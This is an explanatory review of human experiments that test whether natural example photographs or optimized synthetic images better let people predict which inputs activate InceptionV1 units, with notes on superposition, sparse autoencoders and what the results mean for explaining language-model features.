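# Can people predict what activates a neural network unit from example images? Human experiments and their meaning for language-model features

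## Units, example images and synthetic images

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "beagle", by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in that arithmetic, and nobody specifies what each part is for. To find out, researchers often collect the images that make a single part respond most strongly and look for what those images have in common. If nearly all of them show dog heads, the researchers label the part a dog-head detector.

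A label of that sort is a prediction about images that nobody has checked yet. A fairly direct way to test it is to show people the images and see whether they can predict how the same part of the network will respond to new ones. Researchers have run this test in controlled experiments since 2020, mostly on networks that classify photographs. The results also matter for language models, because researchers now explain their internal workings in much the same way, using snippets of text instead of pictures.

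### Units and activations

The earliest of these experiments used InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs from the ImageNet dataset. It is a convolutional neural network (CNN), in which each layer slides small filters across the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel, with one number for each position. The numbers are large where the input matches the filter's pattern and zero where it doesn't.

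To compare whole images, an experimenter needs one number per image. The usual choice is the average over the grid:

a(x) = (1/N) · Σₚ cₚ(x)

Here x is the image, cₚ(x) is the channel's value at position p, and N is the number of positions. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) calls this average a unit. More broadly, a unit is any component someone is trying to explain, such as a single neuron or a direction that combines many neurons. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given input.

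Suppose a channel has only nine positions. A close-up of a dog gives the values 0, 1, 0, 2, 6, 5, 0, 3 and 1, which average to an activation of 2. A photograph with a tiny dog in one corner gives a single 9 and eight zeros, which average to an activation of 1. The second photograph contains the closer match, but the first activates the unit more. To predict the activation, a person has to judge both how much of the picture matches and how closely it matches.

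### Units that respond to several things

Naming a unit after its top images works best when the unit responds to one thing, but many units respond to several. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a well-known case in InceptionV1, unit 55 of the layer mixed4e, which responds to the whiskers and eyes of cat faces, to furry cat legs, and to the shiny fronts of cars. They looked for a subtle property that cats and cars might share and found none. A unit that responds strongly to unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition, under which changing the neuron's activation must also change the model's behaviour for each of the unrelated patterns. Strong responses to unrelated things are enough to make activations hard to predict, whether or not the unit meets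 the stricter definition, because someone who has seen only the cat images has no way to foresee that the unit also responds to cars.

One proposed reason for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more patterns than it has neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent three patterns. A cat's eye drives the first neuron to 1, a car bumper drives the second to 1, and a wheel drives both to 0.7. Each neuron responds to two different patterns, but each pattern still has its own direction in the plane of the two activations. An eye and a bumper in the same picture give (1, 1), which is easy to mistake for a strong wheel, so superposition works well only if the patterns seldom occur together.

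This fits some of what researchers see in real networks. Polysemantic neurons form in one of the small artificial models of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and InceptionV1 has more of them in its later layers, where the patterns are more specific and therefore rarer. But Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

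If patterns lie along directions that do not line up with single neurons, it makes sense to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller-purpose network that does this. Its encoder takes the vector h of a layer's activations and produces a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero. Its decoder D then tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimizes

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

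The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes large values in z, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of z has its own direction in activation space, called a dictionary direction, which ideally represents one pattern. Language-model researchers usually call these entries features. In a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50 percent of the dictionary may hardly ever activate, according to Barez and colleagues, and several entries can encode the same pattern. The training objective also doesn't include human understanding, so only an experiment with people can show whether they find the directions easier to predict than neurons.

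### Real images and optimized ones

The simplest way to show what a unit responds to is to run a large set of photographs through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate the unit, and display the top few, which are called natural exemplars. Researchers can also show minimally activating images, from the bottom of the list, as a contrast. Images from the middle are useful too. For units that detect curves, Olah and colleagues found that the most strongly activating images show curves at the expected angle, while moderately activating ones show rougher curves or curves somewhat off that angle.

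The rival display is a synthetic image, or feature visualization. Nobody photographs it. Software computes, for every pixel, whether a slight change would raise or lower the unit's activation, nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. This is gradient ascent on the input, and it usually starts from random noise. In a simplified form, the image it aims for is

x* = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

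where a(x) is the activation, R(x) is a regularization penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Without some such restraint, the method raises the activation but fills the picture with noise and fine repetitive patterns that mean nothing to a person (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017, *Feature Visualization*). These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images that exploit quirks of a network to produce a wrong response. They appear to arise partly because convolutional networks skip positions and pool values, which puts checkerboard patterns into the gradient.

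Researchers have tried many remedies. They can penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes noise but also weakens real edges. They can randomly shift, rotate and rescale the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes build up. Or they can train a second model on real photographs and search only among the images it can generate. The penalty R in the formula therefore also stands for methods that are not literally penalties. For most of their pictures, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used random shifts and rotations over 2,560 steps, together with a mathematical representation of the image that limits fine detail. They were not sure whether this representation only speeds up the search or also changes which image it produces.

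A further addition deals with variety. Gradient ascent tends to deliver one extreme picture, and a unit may respond to several kinds of thing. So the researcher can optimize a batch of images together and subtract a term for how alike they are:

Σᵢ [ a(xᵢ) − λR(xᵢ) ] − μ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ sim(xᵢ, xⱼ)

*Feature Visualization* measures similarity as the cosine between summaries of the images. Each summary records which channels tend to respond at the same positions. The weight μ controls how strongly the method favors variety.

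One unit in the layer mixed4a shows why varied synthetic images are useful. The synthetic image made without the diversity term has two eyes and downward curves, so a viewer would probably guess that the unit detects the tops of dog heads. The images made with the term include some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggests that the unit detects fur texture instead. The natural exemplars are broadly consistent with this, and they include a spoon whose surface resembles dog fur. However, the diversity term can also introduce irrelevant objects, such as stray eyes, or make the images differ in ways that don't match any natural category.

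### What synthetic images are supposed to add

*Feature Visualization* argues that synthetic images are useful even when photographs are available, because optimization separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. Zimmermann and colleagues explain the argument with the example of dog eyes, which in photographs nearly always appear with dog faces. If a unit responds to the eyes alone, its top photographs will still be full of faces, and a viewer cannot tell from them which of the two matters. Gradient ascent starts from noise and changes the image to raise the activation, so if only the eyes raise it, the optimization does not favor adding the rest of the face. Olah and colleagues make the strong claim that everything in the finished image is there because it made the neuron fire more.

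That inference holds when optimization has no other objective, but the resulting images look like noise, so nobody uses them. With regularization, a mark can appear because it raises the activation, because it makes the picture smoother, or because the two together favour it. The problem is clearest when a second model is used to make the images realistic. If that model has learned to draw eyes only inside faces, an image with eyes will also contain a face, and the viewer faces the same ambiguity as with photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert recognize this problem and place the methods on a spectrum. Weak regularization avoids misleading correlations but yields images with little connection to real use, while strong regularization yields images closer to real use but allows misleading correlations. Dataset photographs are at the strongly regularized extreme.

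Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) add two concerns about synthetic images in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. The patterns a network relies on might be imperceptible to people, in which case a method that makes images look sensible could hide them. An image that maximally activates a unit may also leave out a pattern that produces, say, 70 percent of the maximum activation. This second concern also applies to natural images if a researcher shows only those with the highest activations.

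Olah and colleagues defend synthetic images but recommend using them together with photographs. They suggest using the synthetic image to identify what causes the unit to activate, and the photographs to check how the unit behaves in practice and whether a second kind of input also activates it. The causal argument concerns what information the synthetic image contains. Whether a person can extract that information is a separate question, which looking at attractive examples will not answer.

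### Asking people to predict

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that much of the field judged explanations on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". One alternative they proposed is forward simulation, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. Another is counterfactual simulation, in which the person also sees the output and says what change to the input would alter it. Both tasks need human participants but no real application, such as a clinic, so they are comparatively cheap to run with lay people.

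Applied to a unit, the explanation is a set of reference images, which may be natural exemplars or synthetic images. The input is a query image that the participant has not seen before, and the output is the unit's activation. Few people could look at a photograph and answer "2.4", so the experimenters simplify. In a two-alternative forced choice, the participant sees two query images and must pick the one that activates the unit more. "I don't know" is not an available answer, and pure guessing gives 50 percent correct. (Doshi-Velez and Kim use the similar phrase "binary forced choice" for something else, namely choosing the better of two explanations.)

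A score of 60 percent therefore means much less than it seems to, since someone who learned nothing would get 50. The standard correction assumes that on a fraction k of the trials the participant knows the answer, and on the rest guesses and is right half the time:

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

*Categorizing and comparing psychophysical detection strategies based on biomechanical responses* (Bhatkar, Skufca and colleagues, 2010) gives this model for a different task, in which people standing on a platform had to say during which of two intervals it moved. In the first experiment on units, Borowski and colleagues measured 82 percent accuracy with synthetic images, which was lower than with natural images. Under this model, 82 percent accuracy gives k = 0.64, meaning that participants knew the answer in 64 of every 100 trials and guessed in the other 36, getting 18 of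 those right. The correction also doubles the uncertainty, so the margin of 4 percentage points around the 82 percent becomes 0.08 around k, a range from 0.56 to 0.72.

The formula assumes that people either know the answer or guess, which is doubtful. *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* (Morales, Chiang and Lau, 2015) reviews the evidence from perception research, which for decades has favoured signal detection theory. In that theory, evidence comes in degrees. A participant may notice that one query image has slightly more of the right texture, lean towards it, and be right on 70 percent of such trials. The formula gives k = 0.4, as though the participant had known the answer on 40 percent of these trials and guessed on the rest.

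It also does not account for people who are confident but wrong. Morales and colleagues cite an experiment by Lamy, Salti and Bar-Haim in which participants reported seeing a target but gave the wrong location in 11 percent of cases at short exposures and 3.9 percent at long ones. Bhatkar and colleagues added a category for misleading signals to their own model for a related reason. Polysemantic units could cause similar mistakes. If a unit responds to both cats and the fronts of cars, but all nine reference images show cats, a careful participant could confidently choose a picture with something cat-like in it over the front of a car. It is therefore safer to read k as accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1, than as the share of trials on which the participant understood the unit.

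## Choosing which of two images activates a unit

Borowski and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind to find out how useful synthetic images are, with natural exemplars as a simple baseline. Participants did better with natural exemplars as the explanation, choosing the correct query image in 92 percent of trials, compared with 82 percent with synthetic images. How much this difference matters depends on what the participants saw and how hard the choice was.

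### One trial

The participant sits in a darkened chamber, 60 centimetres from a screen, with their chin on a rest. The screen shows twenty images for one unit. Nine reference images on the right activate the unit very strongly, and nine on the left activate it minimally. The two query images in the middle are both photographs. One comes from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom, and the participant has to pick the one from the top.

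Participants choose a query image by clicking one of the three numbers shown with it, which also records their confidence (1 for not confident, 2 for somewhat confident and 3 for very confident). There is no time limit, but the computer records how long they take to answer. After every trial, a green box around the correct image shows participants whether they were right.

The task requires no knowledge of convolutional networks. The experimenters told lay participants that they were looking at a computer program's "favorite images" and "non-favorite images," and asked which of the two images in the middle would also be a favorite.

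The experiment compared three conditions. The eighteen reference images were all natural in the first and all synthetic in the second. In the third, participants saw no reference images, only the two query photographs. This condition tested whether people could score well from the queries alone, as they might if strongly activating photographs tended to be busier or more colourful than the others.

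### Where the images came from

The network was InceptionV1, which consists largely of nine blocks called Inception modules, named mixed3a to mixed5b from early to late. Each module processes its input along four parallel branches. Three end in filters of different sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5), and the fourth begins by pooling neighbouring values. Borowski and colleagues picked one channel at random from every branch of every module, which gave 36 units. They also added one unit per module that looked especially easy to interpret, taking most of these from a published overview by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. This brought the total to 45.

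They averaged each channel's values before the step that turns negative numbers into zeros, so a minimally activating image can contain something that lowers the unit's value rather than just lack what raises it.

To find the natural images, they ran all 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set through the network and sorted them by activation, separately for each unit. They wanted enough images for 20 participants to see different sets, so the plan was to take

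(9 reference images + 1 query image) × 20 sets = 200 photographs

from each end of the list. They would divide each 200 by rank into ten groups of 20, and build every set from one photograph per group. That way each set would cover the same range of activations, and the result would not depend on a few lucky photographs. The query images would come from the most extreme group, to make the choice as clear as possible.

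Because of a bug, the code put every 10th photograph into the same set instead of every 20th, so the experiments used 110 photographs from each end. The minimally activating query still came from the 20 lowest, but the strongly activating one came from ranks 91 to 110, so it activated the unit less strongly than most of the reference images beside it. The error probably matters little, since rank 110 out of 50,000 is still in the top 0.25%.

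The synthetic images were made with the method of *Feature Visualization*, including its diversity term. For the minimally activating images, the optimization was reversed to lower the activation. The fully optimized images activate the units about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs do. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimization once a synthetic image matched the photographs in activation. The resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything recognizable, so the fully optimized images represent the method more fairly, even though their activations are far outside the range that photographs produce.

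### The main result

Ten people took part in the first experiment. All were familiar with convolutional networks, and most also knew of feature visualization, but none knew the study's purpose. Each completed 45 main trials in every condition, one per unit, with different query photographs each time.

Participants were right in 92 ± 2 percent of trials with natural reference images and 82 ± 4 percent with synthetic ones, or about 36 and 81 mistakes in 450 trials. With no reference images, accuracy was close to chance. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, accuracy was 0.84 with natural images and 0.64 with synthetic ones.

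People scored near chance without reference images, so the query photographs alone gave them little information about which one activated the unit. Nearly all of the improvement in the other two scores therefore came from the reference images. This shows that synthetic images carry information people can use, which was an open question before this experiment.

On trials they got right, participants also answered about 3.7 seconds sooner on average with natural images than with synthetic ones, and they rated themselves very confident much more often. The difference in speed rules out the possibility that people did better with natural images because they studied them for longer.

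Inattention doesn't explain it either. Borowski and colleagues included catch trials, in which one query image was an exact copy of a reference image, and participants missed only 2 of 180. The researchers also repeated six trials per condition at the end. Participants mostly gave the same answers when they had reference images of either kind, and were less consistent without them. However, many remembered the repeated trials, which makes this weaker evidence of consistency.

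Borowski and colleagues chose the most extreme queries they could to measure the best performance people can reach, so 92 percent is not an estimate of how predictable units are in general. They warn that less extreme queries could give lower scores, and later experiments confirmed this.

### Which units and which people

Natural images helped people more than synthetic ones in most layers and in all four branches, though not for every unit. Early layers tend to contain units for stripes, colours and textures, and late layers units for objects and their parts. Borowski and colleagues found no trend for the simple patterns to be easier to recognize in synthetic images, although they had expected one. Only the very first and very last modules seemed slightly harder than the rest, with both kinds of reference image.

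The differences between individual units are more informative, although each unit received only ten answers per condition. Participants made no mistakes on some units. These tended to respond to clear object parts or shapes, so the two sides of the screen showed, for instance, dogs against humans, or round things against angular ones. For one unit in mixed4d, participants gave only 4 correct answers out of 10 with synthetic images, no better than guessing, but 9 with natural images. For a unit in mixed5b, they gave 4 correct answers with natural images and 9 with synthetic ones. Synthetic images are therefore the better explanation for some units, but someone who looks at only one kind of image cannot tell in advance which units those are.

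Borowski and colleagues looked for patterns in the difficult cases. In some, the reference images were too varied to suggest a common theme. In others, the shared property was something people have no word for, or a very small part of the picture, such as an eye. Sometimes the correct query also resembled both the strongly and the minimally activating reference images. For one unit in mixed4a, the correct query was a photograph of a frog. The strongly activating synthetic images had eyes and earthy colours, and the minimally activating ones had eyes and something like limbs, so both sets fit a frog.

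Even so, 8 of the 10 participants got the frog right. The experimenters report that they were often surprised when participants found the correct image, and could not explain how participants had done it. A person can predict a unit's response from a general resemblance in colour or texture without being able to say what the unit responds to, so a high score does not guarantee that anyone could name the unit accurately from its top images.

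Borowski and colleagues ran a second experiment with 10 experts and 13 non-experts to test whether the task requires expertise. The two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), and both did better with natural images. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but the reference images had a very large effect in the same data, so expertise matters much less than the choice of images. Experts who had used feature visualization did not clearly differ from those who had only heard of it.

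Another worry about synthetic images is that researchers publish the prettiest ones. The nine hand-picked units in the first experiment help check this. Participants were slightly more accurate on these than on random units, but the difference was not significant for natural images (p = 0.59) or synthetic ones (p = 0.18) separately. It was significant when the researchers pooled both kinds of image (p = 0.035). Hand-picking therefore seems to have a small effect, at least on this task. A unit whose images look muddled to a researcher can still be fairly easy to predict when the two images to choose from differ as much as they did here.

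### One image or nine, with or without a contrast

Several participants in the first experiment said the minimally activating images had been crucial, because if they could easily see which query image belonged with those, the other one had to be the answer. Borowski and colleagues therefore varied the display in the second experiment. They showed either one or nine strongly activating images, with or without the same number of minimally activating ones.

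The experiment covered 80 units from five of the nine modules, divided into four sets of 20. Each participant saw a different set with each display, and the pairing of sets and displays varied across participants, so a display could not score higher merely because its units were easier.

| Reference images on the screen | Natural | Synthetic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 strongly activating | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% | 9 points |
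| 1 strongly and 1 minimally activating | plotted only | plotted only | natural higher |
| 9 strongly activating | plotted only | plotted only | natural higher |
| 9 strongly and 9 minimally activating | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% | 19 points |

Borowski and colleagues state percentages only for the smallest and largest displays, and show the other two in a chart. (For a single synthetic image, they give 65 percent in the abstract and 64 in the results section.) They report that adding examples and adding contrasting images each tended to raise accuracy for both kinds of image, with larger gains for natural images. From the smallest display to the largest, accuracy rose by 18 points for natural images and 8 for synthetic ones. The stated percentages are not enough to work out how much of each gain came from the extra examples and how much from the contrast.

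More photographs would help to narrow down what the unit responds to. One photograph of a brown dog on a lawn leaves open whether the unit responds to dogs, brown fur or grass. If the next eight show dogs of various colours indoors, on beaches and in cars, dogs are the only one of the three that fits every photograph. More synthetic images should help in the same way, but they may do so less efficiently, because some of the variety that the diversity term produces is unrelated to the unit.

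The contrasting images help in a different way, by showing the participant what the wrong answer looks like. This is useful even to someone who can't tell what the right answer has in common with its references. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) points out that a person can solve a later trial of the same type by elimination.

When people predicted a unit's response to extreme photographs, seeing a single photograph with no contrast helped them about as much as seeing eighteen synthetic images with contrast and variety. The table shows 73 percent accuracy with the single photograph and 72 percent with the synthetic images.

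### How stable the gap is

The second experiment also repeats the first, because its largest display is the one the first used throughout. Accuracy with natural images was almost the same in both, at 92 and 91 percent. Accuracy with synthetic images fell from 82 to 72 percent, more than the stated margins would suggest.

Those margins reflect how much the participants differed from one another, but not how much the score might change with a different sample of units. Three quarters of the units in the second experiment were new. Some units have much more readable synthetic images than others, as the cases above show, so a new sample could plausibly shift the average. Including lay people is less likely to explain the difference, since they did about as well as the experts. Lack of practice is also unlikely to explain it, because each participant completed 80 trials with synthetic images in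 the second experiment, compared with 45 in the first.

Zimmermann and colleagues, a team that includes most of the same researchers, later ran the comparison a third time, online and with far more people. They recruited 260 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Half saw only natural reference images and half only synthetic ones. Each person answered nine main trials, all on units from the 3×3 branches. The researchers excluded anyone who failed checks set in advance, one of which required getting two of three catch trials right.

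Accuracy was 84 ± 3 percent with natural images and 65 ± 3 percent with synthetic ones. Each participant saw only one kind of image, so the difference cannot be due to natural images making people less patient with synthetic ones or teaching them something about the units. Natural images gave higher accuracy in all three runs, by 10, 19 and 19 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is well supported. The 82 percent usually quoted for synthetic images is the highest of their three results.

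### What participants thought of the synthetic images

Before the main trials, Borowski and colleagues also asked participants how intuitive they found a unit's synthetic images as an explanation of its natural exemplars. Participants saw the two sets side by side and answered with a slider that ran from −100 to +100. All three units came from the hand-picked group, so the ratings should have been close to the best that synthetic images could get.

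The ratings varied greatly from person to person and averaged close to neutral. In the second experiment, participants rated the same units again at the end, after about an hour of looking at synthetic images. Their ratings rose slightly on average, but the increase was significant for only one of the three units.

In interviews afterwards, people said some of the synthetic images made sense to them and others did not. A few found them exhausting. Four said their gut feeling was more reliable than further thought. Participants said they relied on colours, edges, orientations, repeated patterns and small objects, and most said they had changed their strategy along the way. Lay participants especially found the feedback after each trial helpful. Each trial used a new unit, so they must have been learning what kinds of resemblance matter in general, rather than anything about a particular unit.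 A researcher who browses synthetic images without feedback gets no such training and might do worse.

### Whether the comparison is fair to synthetic images

The natural reference images had an advantage unrelated to how well they explain a unit, because they came from the same end of the same sorted list of photographs as the correct query. ImageNet's validation set contains 50 photographs for each of 1,000 categories, so the top 110 for a unit in a late layer may come largely from a few categories, with similar subjects, backgrounds and framing.

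Suppose a unit responds to floppy ears, and nearly all its top photographs show beagles and basset hounds. A participant who has seen nine hounds and has to choose between another hound and a bus will choose the hound, whether they think the unit responds to ears, short fur or dogs in general. A synthetic image might show only the ears, which would describe the unit more accurately, but the participant would first have to recognize the odd shapes as ears.

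Borowski and colleagues describe the task in much the same way on their project page, as a question of which central image is more similar to the strongly activating references. A recent variant, in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), tests only this judgement. Participants see 24 photographs from one end of a channel's range and choose which of two other groups of 24 matches them. One group comes from the same end and the other from the opposite end. A high score shows that the photographs at each end look alike to people, who can do the task without forming any idea of what the channel computes.

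Borowski and colleagues acknowledge the objection that strongly activating photographs may simply look more like each other than synthetic images do. They reply that synthetic images are supposed to explain how a unit responds to natural images, because those are what a network processes in real applications. They therefore consider natural queries the right test, and if photographs prepare people better for it, they count that as a real merit of photographs.

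This seems right as an answer to the practical question. Someone who wants to know which photographs will activate a unit should look at photographs, and a synthetic image that people cannot connect with photographs is of little help, however pure its content. There is also evidence that the difficulty lies partly in the synthetic images themselves. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) compares how InceptionV1 processes synthetic and natural images of the same class. For each layer, the researchers correlated the activations that the two kinds of image produced. They scaled the result so that 1 meant the activations were as similar as those from two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant they were no more similar than those from photographs of different classes.

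The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier part, for example, the activations for photographs of cats differed from those for the synthetic cat image about as much as from those for photographs of pizzas. These synthetic images were made for output units, each of which stands for a whole class, whereas Borowski and colleagues tested units further inside the network, so the result does not apply directly to their experiment. But if the network reaches a high activation through different processing for synthetic images than for photographs, it would not be surprising that people struggle to use synthetic images to predict how a unit responds to photographs.

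The reply is weaker on the question of causes, which was the original argument for synthetic images. In the example of the hounds, the participant gets full marks without learning that the ears matter. To test for that knowledge, an experimenter needs queries that separate the ears from the rest of the dog, and two unrelated photographs from opposite ends of the list seldom do. When Zimmermann and colleagues made both queries from the same photograph by covering different parts of it, the advantage of natural references disappeared. This suggests that the advantage does depend on comparing different photographs, as the objection holds. It doesn't vindicate synthetic images, though, because they failed to pull ahead on the very kind of question they are supposed to be good at. (That task is also harder, which leaves less room for any difference to show.)

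Shared subject matter probably explains only part of the advantage of natural images, even in the original experiment. Participants also did better with natural images in most of the early layers, where many units respond to stripes or colours, so it should help less that two photographs both show dogs. For one unit in mixed3a, the contrast between horizontal and vertical stripes was obvious in the photographs but hard to make out in the synthetic images. This looks like a shortcoming of the synthetic images, and Borowski and colleagues suspect that the diversity term and the use of the same settings for every layer contributed to it.

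If so, better synthetic images might close the gap, and newer methods try to make them more like photographs. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) take the patches of real photographs that activate a unit most and optimize an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. They report, partly from a user study, that this gives more understandable images than three earlier methods. It also brings back the problem of misleading correlations, because a unit for animal faces will have grass in many of its top patches. To counter this, they weight the activations by how much each contributes to the unit's response.

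*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced a lighter constraint. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. The method fixes the strengths at their average over natural images and optimizes only the positions. In an experiment with 174 people, those who saw these images predicted the responses of output units better than those who saw images made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. The latter group did not do significantly better than people who saw no reference images. But this was a covering task like that of Zimmermann and colleagues, and no group saw natural exemplars. The experiment shows that synthetic images can be more helpful than those Borowski and colleagues tested, but not whether they can match a set of nine photographs.

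## Predicting what happens when part of an image is covered

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the causal argument for synthetic images with a task whose two query images are copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered. Someone who knows what makes a unit activate should be able to tell which copy still contains it.

The task is based on the idea that understanding a causal relation includes knowing how a change in one thing affects the other. With the unit that responds to dogs' eyes, people need to know which part of the dog matters before they can say whether hiding the head or the hind legs would lower the unit's activation more. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation, people come up with such a change themselves. Zimmermann and colleagues simplified this to a choice between two ready-made changes so that they could test hundreds of people.

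### How a trial works

Participants see up to nine reference images on the left of the screen, all of which activate the unit strongly. On the right, they see an intact photograph and, below it, two copies, each with a plain square over a different part. They pick the copy they think activates the unit more and rate their confidence from 1 to 3. They see no minimally activating reference images, so they can't find the answer by spotting which copy resembles such images.

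The instructions used an easy, made-up example. The reference images contain birdlike shapes, and the photograph shows a bird and a dog. One copy of the photograph hides the bird and the other hides the dog. The correct choice is the copy that hides the dog, because the bird is still visible.

For the real trials, Zimmermann and colleagues ran about 600,000 ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1. For each unit, the 20 photographs with the highest activations became candidates for the queries, and the next highest became the natural references. They then tried a square of 90 × 90 pixels at every possible position p on a query photograph x and kept two of the results:

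wrong answer: the p that makes a(x covered at p) smallest

right answer: the p that makes a(x covered at p) largest

The square is the average colour of the pixels it hides. Its sides are 40 percent as long as the image's, so it covers 16 percent of the area. The two positions can overlap.

The network might have reacted to the grey-brown square itself, since a square like that is unusual in the middle of a photograph. To check, the researchers compared the network's top five predictions with and without the square, and the predictions overlapped for 97.8 percent of the images. They also checked whether people could succeed just by matching categories. Few of the natural references had the same ImageNet label as the query photograph, but ImageNet has so many dog breeds that two very similar photographs can easily have different labels.

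The experiment covered 18 units, one from the 3×3 branch and one from the pooling branch of each of the nine Inception modules. All 18 had appeared in the first laboratory experiment. Each participant saw only one kind of reference image and answered 18 main trials, one per unit, without feedback. Each condition had 50 participants, five for each of ten sets of query photographs.

The researchers fixed the rules for excluding people before they collected the data. A participant had to

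- get a whole block of four practice trials right within five attempts;
- answer at least two of three very easy catch trials correctly;
- choose each side of the screen at least once;
- spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions;
- finish the experiment in between 90 seconds and 15 minutes.

Participants without references had lower minimum times and did not need a perfect practice block, because the practice trials had no obvious answer without references. The practice rule therefore removed weak performers only from the groups with references, which may have slightly inflated those groups' scores.

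### References help a little, and the kind hardly matters

The researchers also tested two conditions that they thought might work better than synthetic or natural references alone. One mixed the two kinds, as Olah and colleagues recommend. The other used natural images with everything blurred except the square region that activates the unit most, which comes close to showing participants the answer. The two lead researchers also completed every trial in every condition to estimate the best performance people could reach.

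| Reference images | Lay participants | Experts | Seconds per trial (lay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% | 7.1 |
| Nine natural | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% | 6.1 |
| Five natural and four synthetic | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 7.8 |
| Nine natural, blurred except for one region | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% | 9.0 |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% | 3.9 |

(The abstract gives 68 percent for synthetic references, one point more than the results section.)

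Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect accuracy), references raised the score from 0.20 to about 0.34. They helped far more when people chose between two different photographs.

The margins are two standard errors, so the difference between synthetic and natural references is 0 with a margin of about 5 points. Synthetic images could still have a small causal advantage, but a large one is unlikely, at least for these units. People did no better with the mixed display than with either kind of image alone, so they did not manage to combine the supposed precision of synthetic images with the readability of photographs.

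The low scores were probably not due to carelessness. Participants with references took about two to five seconds longer per trial than those without. The experts, who had designed the task and knew the photographs well, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the lay participants.

### Rules that ignore the unit

Participants without references scored 60 percent, well above chance, even though they knew nothing about the unit. They could do this because units tend to respond to the more interesting parts of a photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how far such a hunch can go by scoring four simple rules on the same trials:

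- Choosing the copy whose square is farther from the centre was right 49 percent of the time.
- Choosing the copy that leaves the main object most visible was right 63 percent of the time.
- Choosing the copy whose square hides the region with less contrast, such as plain sky, was also right 63 percent of the time.
- Choosing the copy whose square hides the region people are less likely to look at, according to a model of human gaze, was right 61 percent of the time.

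People who studied nine images of what activates a unit scored only about 4 percentage points higher than a rule that measures contrast. The 63 percent for the main-object rule is the average score of three researchers who each judged every photograph. A majority vote among the three gives 70 percent, more than any group of lay participants achieved. That comparison slightly favors the researchers, because a vote cancels out individual mistakes and the participants' answers were not combined this way. About a third of the trials had no clear main object, and for those the researchers replaced the judgements with random choices.

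The pattern of answers suggests that many participants used something like these rules even when they had references. Cohen's kappa measures how often two sets of answers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pairs of people who saw natural references had an average kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.14 for pairs who saw synthetic references. When both answers are equally common, chance agreement is 50 percent, so a kappa of 0.33 means that two people gave the same answer on about two thirds of the trials, and a kappa of 0.14 means that they did so on 57 percent.

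People will agree on some trials simply because they are often right. If two people are each right on 67 percent of trials and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.67² + 0.33² = 56 percent of trials, which gives a kappa of 0.12. People who saw synthetic references agreed barely more than that, so their mistakes were nearly unrelated. People who saw natural references agreed much more, so they also tended to make the same mistakes.

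The gaze rule is a likely source of those shared mistakes. Participants with natural references agreed with this model of where people look on about 70 percent of trials, and with the network on 67 percent. Their kappa with the gaze rule, 0.40, is the highest in the comparison. Participants without references also followed the rule fairly closely, with a kappa of 0.32. Seeing photographs of what activates the unit apparently did not stop people from favouring whatever draws their attention.

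### Easy units and hard ones

Accuracy varied far more between units than between kinds of reference. One unit in the pooling branch of mixed5a was easy in every condition, apparently because it responds to a combination of yellow and black that people can spot quickly. For most units, accuracy was close to or only somewhat above the 50 percent expected from guessing. For one unit in the pooling branch of mixed3b, it was clearly below 50 percent, so people must have shared a wrong idea about this unit or its photographs.

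Some trials were also harder because the two squares had similar effects. Suppose a photograph activates a unit at 10, and a square in one position lowers this to 4 while a square in the other lowers it to 9. The researchers divide the difference by the original activation, which gives (9 − 4)/10 = 0.5. If the results were 7 and 9, the relative difference would be only 0.2, and even a person with a good idea of what activates the unit might hesitate.

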